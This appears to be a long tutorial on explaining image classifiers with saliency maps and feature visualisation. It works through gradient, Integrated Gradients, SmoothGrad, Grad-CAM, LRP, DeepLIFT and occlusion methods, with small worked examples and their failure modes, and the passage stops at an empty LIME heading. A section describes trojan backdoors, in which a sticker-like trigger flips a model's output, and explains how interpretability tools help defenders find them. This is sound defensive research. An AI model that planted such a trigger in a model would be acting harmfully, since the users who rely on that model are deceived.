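# Explaining deep networks with saliency maps and feature visualisation: how the methods work, how they mislead and how to check them

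## What an explanation of a deep network is for, and the terms needed

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program fits a set of examples. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights about why the network labels one photograph "dog" and another "tennis ball". Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to explain such outputs. Two of its oldest tools for image networks are the saliency map, which scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one output, and feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Engineers use both to debug models and to look for hidden sabotage. Both tools produce pictures that may look convincing but carry very little information about the model.

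### From pixels to scores

A colour photograph enters an image classifier as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* took a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returned a probability for each of 1,000 classes. It had eight layers. The first layer slid 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, over the image and recorded how strongly each filter matched at each position. The next layers applied filters to the previous layer's output in a similar way, and the last layers combined the results into one score per class.

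A unit is any part of this machinery whose activation (the size of its response) an observer can measure. It may be a single neuron, a channel (the responses of one filter across the whole image) or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a ReLU, or rectified linear function. A ReLU is just max(x, 0): it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a feed-forward network as a nest of such steps, which for three layers comes to

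f(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the input, each W holds the weights of a layer and each b its biases. The numbers that come out are the logits, the raw class scores. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one and can serve as probabilities.

Explaining a class's logit is different from explaining its probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. If a network has two classes with logits 5 and 3, the probability of the first is about 0.88. If the second logit drops to 1, that probability rises to 0.98, although the first logit hasn't changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built their pictures of a class from its logit. They also tried using the probability, but the pictures came out poorly.

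The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input number. Each entry gives the rate at which the logit would change if that number changed by a tiny amount and all the others stayed fixed. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the layers, by the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights. Because the gradient describes only tiny changes, a zero entry does not show that an input is irrelevant. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 computes 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 on the inputs 3 and 1. The ReLU leaves the 4 unchanged, and the gradient for the first input is 2. On the inputs 0 and 1 the sum is −2, so the ReLU returns 0 and the gradient for the first input is also 0, even though raising that input to 2 would switch the neuron on.

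### Two questions, and where the tools came from

Saliency maps are meant to explain why a network gave a particular output for a particular input, while feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit responds to across inputs. The answers can differ, so an accurate description of a unit may be a bad explanation of a particular output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the activation of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly. In a picture of a car, the channel responded to the lettering on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the channel responded to faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

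Feature visualisation is the older of the two tools. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues sought qualitative interpretations of what the upper layers of a network represent. They changed an input step by step to increase the activation of one unit. A later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), credits them with introducing this procedure under the name activation maximisation.

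Zeiler and Fergus objected that this method needs a carefully chosen starting point and doesn't show how much an image can vary while the unit still responds. They took real images that strongly activated a unit and projected its activation back to the pixels through a second network that runs the same operations in reverse. Second-layer units responded to corners and coloured edges, third-layer units to textures, and fifth-layer units to whole objects such as keyboards. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it responded to the grass behind the objects. The projections also exposed gaps and artefacts in the early layers of a leading network of the time. Classification improved when Zeiler and Fergus shrank that network's first filters from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them in smaller steps.

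A month later Simonyan and colleagues derived both tools in one paper from the same quantity, the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. Starting from a blank image and repeatedly adjusting it along the gradient produces a picture of the class that is not tied to any particular photograph. Computing the gradient once, at a given photograph, produces a saliency map for that photograph.

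### Some distinctions

Saliency maps and feature visualisations are post hoc explanations, meaning that a researcher computes them after training, for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short list of if-then rules. Post hoc explanations are attractive because they do not require giving up predictive performance, as Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

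An explanation is local if it holds for one input and others close to it, and global if it describes the model's behaviour on all inputs. Saliency maps are local, sometimes extremely so. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may give a very different map. A feature visualisation is meant to show something global about one unit, though it uses only one image or a handful.

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Computing a gradient requires the weights, but covering parts of an image and recording the change in the output only requires running the model. Outside auditors often can't get the weights, so they are limited to methods of the second kind. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) makes a similar distinction between model-specific methods, which depend on how the model works inside, and model-agnostic methods, which apply to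 any model.

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones for a model's decisions. Its output will sound right because it was trained to sound right, but nothing ties that output to the model's computation. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

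### How the surveys sort the methods, and what they report about tests

The large surveys distinguish post hoc explanations from interpretable models but agree on little else. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which covers about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define explainability relative to an audience, since what is clear to a data scientist may be useless to a patient. They sort post hoc techniques into text explanations, visualisations, local explanations, explanations by example, explanations by simplification, and feature relevance. These categories overlap. A saliency map shows relevance scores for one input as a picture, so it fits three of them. They also complain that there is "absolutely no consistency" in how the field uses words such as saliency map, heatmap and attribution.

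*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews over 300 works and sorts them by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. It places feature visualisation, which it calls feature synthesis, among the post hoc methods for single neurons, but omits saliency maps over inputs because input attribution is outside its scope. It lists *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) among the earlier reviews that deal mostly with work it excludes. The two methods are therefore covered in partly separate literatures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sorts explanations by what they assign credit to: parts of the input, human concepts or training examples. Saliency maps belong to the first group.

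The surveys are not encouraging about whether the methods work. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found no agreed metric for the quality of an explanation and thought that claims of explainability had no solid basis without one. Räuker and colleagues reported that there were no widely accepted benchmarks, that many works did no more than inspect a method's output, and that cherry-picked examples were common. They write that explanations are hypotheses, which the field too often presents as conclusions. Two years later, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) identified few post hoc methods that are consistently faithful; the faithfulness of input-importance scores varied with the task and the model. A thesis of November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only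 through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

There is a structural reason this has been so slow. Wang and colleagues point out that an attribution method must score every input feature from a single prediction. That gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, and infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. An ordinary trained network has no known correct scores to check against, so a researcher has to add further requirements, and different requirements give different maps.

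### The place of explanation in trustworthy AI

Policy documents usually list explainability as one of several properties an acceptable system should have. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a review of 32 sets of AI principles, of which 28 cover explainability and 26 of those also discuss fairness. The European Commission's guidelines, which they summarise, include transparency alongside technical robustness and safety, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability.

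The survey connects explanation to fairness, accountability, robustness and privacy. For fairness, an explanation may show that a model relies on a feature that stands in for a protected one, as a postcode can in credit scoring. For accountability, it gives auditors something to examine. Explanations can help or harm robustness and privacy. They can show a developer which small changes to an input would alter the prediction, but an attacker can use the same information, and they may also expose confidential details of the model or its data. The survey also mentions work in which post hoc techniques produced fair-looking explanations of unfair models, which is a good reason to agree with its position that explainability is not sufficient for responsible use.

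### Two objections

Lipton argued in 2016 that researchers use "interpretability" to cover several different aims: grounds for trust, hints about causes in the world, assurance that a model will cope with new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and evidence of fairness. In each case, accuracy on test data fails to capture something people care about. Lipton's example, from earlier work by Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave asthma patients a lower risk. The data supported this, since hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

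Lipton recommends that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation state its objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it. Otherwise, developers may optimise explanations to satisfy the people who ask for them. Lipton compares this with admissions decisions that cite "leadership" or "originality" and disguise discrimination.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation may even predict the same outputs as the model from different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the first model's outputs well with a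 rule about race, but that rule would misdescribe what the first model computes.

Rudin also objects that saliency maps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In one illustration, two maps of the same photograph of a dog, one showing evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", look essentially the same. Readers cannot see this similarity if a paper shows only the map for the correct class.

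For saliency maps, the complaint illustrated by the husky and the flute is more serious than the argument about imitation. The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to a second model that imitates the first, whereas a gradient is an exact property of the network at one point. Any error lies in the conclusion a person draws from the gradient, so computing it more exactly would not remove the problem.

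Rudin's solution is to build interpretable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) records Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy. This is persuasive for tables of meaningful features, where Rudin finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones. It is harder to apply to images, where, as Rudin grants, deep learning brought major gains and interpretability is much more difficult to define. Lipton adds that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Work on interpretable design now extends to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accepts that post hoc methods can succeed in principle but argues that they come with no guarantee, because ordinary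 training optimises only prediction.

### Why backdoor researchers took up these tools

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden association that an attacker has put into a model between a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of an image, and an output the attacker chose. The model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes backdoors that enter through the training data, the weights, and the architecture, where they can survive retraining on clean data.

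Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the defender does not have the trigger that activates it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the two standard measurements. Clean accuracy is the probability that the model labels an unaltered test image correctly. Attack success rate is the probability that it gives the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present. The earliest experiments with visible patches showed that attack success rate can be close to 100 per cent while clean accuracy stays almost unchanged. A defender can measure clean accuracy on any test set but needs the trigger to measure attack success rate.

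This makes a method that examines the model itself attractive, and feature visualisation suits the job better than saliency maps. A saliency map needs an input, so it might mark the trigger only if the defender happens to have an image that contains it. Feature visualisation needs no such image because it searches the space of inputs by optimisation. Räuker and colleagues say the advantage of synthesis methods is that they don't depend on any particular dataset. Several backdoor detectors run a similar search.

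Backdoors have also become useful to people who study explanations but have no particular interest in security. A researcher who plants a flaw in a network knows what a correct explanation of that flaw would have to show, and this knowledge is missing for an ordinary network. Räuker and colleagues recommend tests in which one party implants flaws and explanation tools are judged by how well they help someone else find them.

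## Computing a saliency map from gradients

The simplest saliency map is a picture of the gradient of a class score, and most later methods try to repair some defect in it. A function small enough to check by hand makes them easier to compare:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and f is the score for some class. The score rises with the total brightness until the total reaches 1, then stays at 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where both pixels are white and the score is 1.

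### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues justified gradient maps by analogy with a linear model. If the score of an image I is w·I + b, the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a particular image I₀:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I evaluated at I₀

A colour pixel has three entries in w. The map uses the largest absolute value of the three, so its brightest points are the pixels where a small change would move the score most.

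At (1, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is (0, 0). The map is blank, even though the score would drop to 0 if both pixels turned black. This is called saturation. The score is already at its maximum, and small changes to the inputs no longer affect it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a one-input version of this function to show that the gradient violates a requirement they call sensitivity, which says that if an input differs from a reference input in a single feature and the network's outputs for the two differ, that feature should get a nonzero score. They write that in practice this makes gradient maps focus on irrelevant features.

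### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its pixel:

score of pixel i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input was introduced to make saliency maps sharper. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, see a better reason for it. Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment, but it does not show how much of the capital comes from each. If someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, multiplying the gradient by the input shows that 105,000 dollars come from the first and 10,000 from the second.

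Multiplying the gradient by the input has side effects. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. If the software codes black as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. Edges in the photograph can also reappear in the map when the gradient has none. Saturation remains a problem too, because any number times a zero gradient is zero, so the scores at (1, 1) are still (0, 0).

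### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by collecting the gradient along a whole route, from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline represents "feature absent", and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, (0, 0), the route in the example passes through the points (α, α). The ReLU is on while 2α is below 1, and the gradient there is (1, 1). For the second half of the route, the gradient is (0, 0). The average gradient is therefore 0.5 for each pixel, and multiplying it by each pixel's change of 1 gives scores of (0.5, 0.5).

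The scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline because adding up a gradient along a route gives the total change in the function. Other routes between the same two points are also complete, but they may divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

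Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a number of points along the route, and completeness can be used to check the result. With five evenly spaced points, each pixel in the example gets 0.4, for a total of 0.8 when it should be 1. With fifty points, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, although a highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The check can detect a poor approximation of the integral but not a bad choice of baseline.

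### What the baseline does

With (1, 0) as the baseline, only the second pixel changes, because the first is already white. The model's score is 1 along the whole route, so Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0). This is as correct as (0.5, 0.5), because Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the image, which is 0 here. The second pixel gets 0.5 in one map and 0 in the other, although the model and the image are the same, so readers can't interpret a map published without its baseline.

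*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example without saturation. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the attributions are (0.5, 0.5) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0).

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal. The second condition matters because someone can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and if that photograph is the baseline, the alterations may show up in the map. They suggest a black image for photographs and an all-zero vector for text. But with a black baseline, as with gradient times input, the black ball gets no attribution, because pixels that are already black do not change along the route.

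Wang and colleagues list alternative baselines such as a blurred copy of the image, random pixels, or the image furthest from the input. The expected gradients method averages the scores over many baselines, often training examples, but the user still has to choose which examples to use. Where no baseline is obviously right, it makes sense to compute the map from several and report how much it changes.

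Other variants change the path. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the pixels with the smallest partial derivatives first, perhaps a tenth of them at a time, to avoid places where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Wang and colleagues conclude that visual noise persists despite all these refinements.

### SmoothGrad

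Gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled with pixels that look randomly chosen. Smilkov and colleagues accepted that the speckle might be a true description of the network, but they suspected that the gradient fluctuates over distances too small to matter. They moved from one image to another that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps M of n noisy copies of the image:

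M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

SmoothGrad gave the best maps with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies improved them little. Its developers compared maps by eye on 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients.

A more coherent map may not describe the network that made the prediction. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, which is a slightly different function. Averaging absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also shows that the noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, so the average includes gradients at invalid images. It estimates the resulting noise at up to 12.6 per cent.

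SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. In the example, a noisy copy has a nonzero gradient only if the noise lowers the total brightness from 2 to below 1. With σ = 0.2, this happens in about one copy in 5,000, so a map made from 50 copies will almost always be blank.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other methods change how the backward pass treats a ReLU. One is deconvolution, the reverse projection that Zeiler and Fergus used. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches the gradient calculation except at the ReLUs. Guided backpropagation, by Springenberg and colleagues, combines the two rules. If z is the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and r is the signal that reaches it on the way back, then:

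- the plain gradient passes r on if z is positive;
- deconvolution passes r on if r is positive;
- guided backpropagation passes r on only if both are positive.

Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, though it often failed on images with a uniform background. The sharpness has a drawback in the example, where f subtracts the ReLU. The signal that reaches the ReLU on the backward pass is therefore −1, and both deconvolution and guided backpropagation block it. They give (0, 0) everywhere, even at (0.2, 0.2), where the gradient is (1, 1) and more light would raise the score. Wang and colleagues note that these methods cannot show negative influence. They can also miss positive influence that passes through a negative weight, as in this example.

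Two further findings count against using guided backpropagation to explain a class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that guided backpropagation's maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when the network's weights are random.

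### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron j divides its share, its relevance Rⱼ, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The best-studied version is the ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Here zⱼᵢ is the activation of input i times its weight, zⱼ is the sum of these products plus the bias, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The neuron from the previous section has weights 2 and −1, a bias of −1, inputs 3 and 1, and an output of 4. If its relevance is also 4, the inputs get 6 and −1, and the bias absorbs the remaining −1.

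Gradient times input gives the same scores, 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 1 = −1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods always agree in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reached the same conclusion by a different argument. The ε-rule therefore does not solve the saturation problem either. For f at (1, 1), it gives (0, 0), and the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance. With other nonlinearities, the rule may fail altogether. A sigmoid turns an input of 0.01 into about 0.5, so the rule multiplies by about 50 at a point where the slope is only 0.25. Practitioners often combine several LRP rules in one network, which these results do not cover.

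DeepLIFT uses a baseline. It replaces the slope of each ReLU with the average slope between the baseline and the input:

(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′)) / (z − z′)

In the example, z goes from 1 at the black baseline to −1 at the input, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore 0.5 and the scores are (0.5, 0.5), the same as for Integrated Gradients but from a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well. The approximation is poor in networks that multiply activations together, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues more broadly that gradient-based methods do not accurately capture conflicts between features.

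DeepLIFT can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) have the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both because it depends only on the function, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

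Researchers disagree about whether LRP is implementation invariant. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) follows Sundararajan and colleagues in saying that it is not, whereas Sarpong and Commey list the standard rules as invariant. The answer must depend on the rule. The ε-rule is invariant where it equals gradient times input, because gradients are invariant.

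The table compares the methods on f at the saturated input and at an input where the score is still rising.

| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.2) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | about (0, 0) | about (0.98, 0.98) |
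| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LRP with the ε-rule | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| DeepLIFT from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) |

### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that differ clearly from class to class. Instead of going back to the pixels, Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where units respond to things like object parts and the network still keeps track of position. The method has four steps:

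1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps Aᵏ, one grid of activations for each channel of the layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class logit yᶜ with respect to every activation, and average it over the Z positions of each map to get a weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

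Suppose a layer has two feature maps, A¹ = [[4, 0], [0, 2]] with a weight of 0.5 and A² = [[0, 0], [0, 8]] with a weight of −0.25. The weighted maps are [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and [[0, 0], [0, −2]], which add up to [[2, 0], [0, −1]]. The ReLU turns this into [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The bottom right corner contains the strongest activation in the layer and on balance counts against the class, but its value in the finished map is 0, the same as the two corners with no activation.

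Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only features that raise the class score, and because the maps located objects less well without it. To see the evidence against a class, they reverse the sign of the gradients. The weights in the example become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map becomes [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which shows the corner that the ReLU had set to zero. Both maps are useful for investigating a wrong prediction.

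The averaging in step 2 can also mislead. The weight of 0.5 for A¹ might come from a gradient of 0.5 at every position, or from a gradient of 2 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. In the second case, the activation of 2 in the bottom right has no local effect on the score, but Grad-CAM still counts it as evidence. HiResCAM, one of many variants that Sarpong and Commey describe, avoids this by multiplying gradients and activations position by position.

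Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the network shrinks the image before the last convolutional layer. In VGG, a standard network of the time, that layer outputs a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outlines of a published heatmap come from the enlargement in step 4, which adds no information.

Earlier layers can have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from them distinguish less well between classes. To get finer detail, they proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. For a tiger cat, the result shows the stripes and pointed ears. All of that detail comes from guided backpropagation, which is a reason to distrust it.

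### Choices that are easy to miss

Software makes several more choices by default that a user may not know about. One is whether to explain the logit or the probability. Suppose a network has two classes with logits x₁ and x₁ − x₂. The gradient of the first logit is (1, 0), so only x₁ seems to matter. But the probability of the first class depends on the difference between the logits, which is x₂, so its gradient is zero for x₁ and positive for x₂, and the two maps highlight different inputs. Using probabilities also brings back saturation, since the gradient of a probability close to 1 is close to zero even if the logits are still sensitive to the input.

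Another choice is whether to keep the sign of the scores. Smilkov and colleagues found that signs are informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but that absolute values give clearer pictures for photographs. A dark ball on a bright background may have a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background may have a positive one, even though both are evidence for "ball". Absolute values treat the two balls alike, but they also make evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it.

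The colour scale can greatly change how a saliency map looks. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps them, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile. Software also tends to stretch each map to fill the colour scale, so a map whose highest score is 0.001 can look as strong as one whose highest score is 0.5. Adebayo and colleagues, who rescaled their own maps, acknowledge that rescaling hides the total of the scores in Integrated Gradients.

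Gradient methods can also score features other than pixels. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) scores wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as patterns of different sizes at different places. For a two-pixel image, a simple wavelet description consists of the average brightness and the difference between the pixels. The function f depends only on the average, so Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives the average a score of 1 and the difference 0, where the pixel version gave (0.5, 0.5). The wavelet scores reveal that f responds to overall brightness and ignores edges, which a pixel map cannot show. Kasmi and colleagues report that their method matches or beats earlier gradient methods in tests on images, sound and three-dimensional scans.

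### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation were developed when image classifiers were convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Through attention, each token takes in a weighted average of information from all the others, using weights that the network computes afresh for every image.

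The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the wavelet method work on vision transformers without changes, because they need only gradients. Grad-CAM needs a grid, so the user has to put the tokens back in the positions of their patches. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, an image 224 pixels wide gives a grid of only 7 by 7. Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, so it has little effect on standard vision transformers, which use a smooth function called GELU instead. DeepLIFT also suits transformers poorly, because attention multiplies activations together.

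The attention weights themselves look like a ready-made saliency map. However, Sarpong and Commey cite work in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction, so the weights are weak evidence of what the prediction depended on. They describe two more elaborate methods as standard. Attention rollout follows attention through all L layers by multiplying the layers' attention matrices A, after averaging each one with the identity matrix I to allow for information that stays in place:

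rollout = ∏ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2, for l = 1 to L

This formula contains no class score, so the map is the same whichever class the user asks about. Transformer relevance propagation, which extends LRP to attention layers, starts from the score of a particular class, so its maps can differ between classes.

A method's performance on convolutional networks doesn't reliably predict its performance on a transformer. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked 11 methods on six measures, using everyday photographs and ten sets of medical images. SmoothGrad came first for images of the eye on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but last overall on ViT-Base, a transformer, where Grad-CAM came first. On CLIP, which uses the same kind of transformer but learned by matching images with text, the best method was occlusion, which covers parts of the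 image and uses no gradients.

An average rank can hide large differences between methods. On everyday photographs with ViT-Base, Grad-CAM tied with a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, but Grad-CAM's maps were nearly three times as sensitive to small changes in the image. Kowsar and colleagues did not include attention rollout or transformer relevance propagation, so we can't tell from their ranking whether methods designed for transformers do better than the older ones.

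## Computing a saliency map by removing parts of the input

Removal methods replace part of the input, run the model again and score the part by how the output changes, whereas a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes. Most removal methods need only the model's outputs, so outside auditors can use them.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 published methods differ in just three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to turn the measurements into a score for each feature. The third choice is easiest to see with the function from the previous section, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). If removing a pixel means making it black, there are only four cases to run: f is 0 when both pixels are black and 1 in the other three. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) show in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*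 that most of the methods below compute different weighted sums of the same set of outputs. They add that two networks computing the same function always get the same scores from such methods, which is not true of DeepLIFT.

### Occlusion and ablation

The grey square that Zeiler and Fergus slid across photographs was an early removal method. Sliding-window occlusion scores each position of the square by the fall in the output:

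score of patch i = f(x) − f(x with patch i replaced)

A window of 64 by 64 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions inside an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the map takes 441 runs of the model. Feature ablation is the same calculation for any group of inputs the user chooses, such as all the pixels of one object. Covert and colleagues use the same name for retraining the model without a feature, which shows how useful the feature is for learning the task. That may differ from how much an existing model relies on it.

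In the example, blacking out either pixel alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives (0, 0). Blacking out both lowers the score to 0. The zeros correctly measure the effect of removing each pixel alone, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that neither pixel matters.

### Random masks and learned masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts of the image at once, at random. They draw a 7 by 7 grid of ones and zeros, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it, so that the hidden regions fade to black. The score of a pixel λ is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

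S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here N is the number of masks, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average visibility, which is 0.5 if ones and zeros are equally likely. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. In one photograph of several sheep, the maps showed that the network recognised only the white sheep and mistook the black one for a cow.

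In the example, the output is 1 whenever either pixel is visible, so RISE gives (1, 1). A third pixel that f ignored would get 0.75, the average output over all four cases. Only the differences between pixels' RISE scores are therefore informative.

Learned masks replace random sampling with a search. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) describes a version called Meaningful Perturbations, which looks for the smallest change to the image that greatly lowers the class score. Other versions look for a small region that is enough to keep the score high. These searches can give different answers. In the example, both pixels must be deleted to lower the score, but either pixel alone is enough to keep it high. Unlike the other methods here, learned masks usually need gradients to guide the search.

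### LIME

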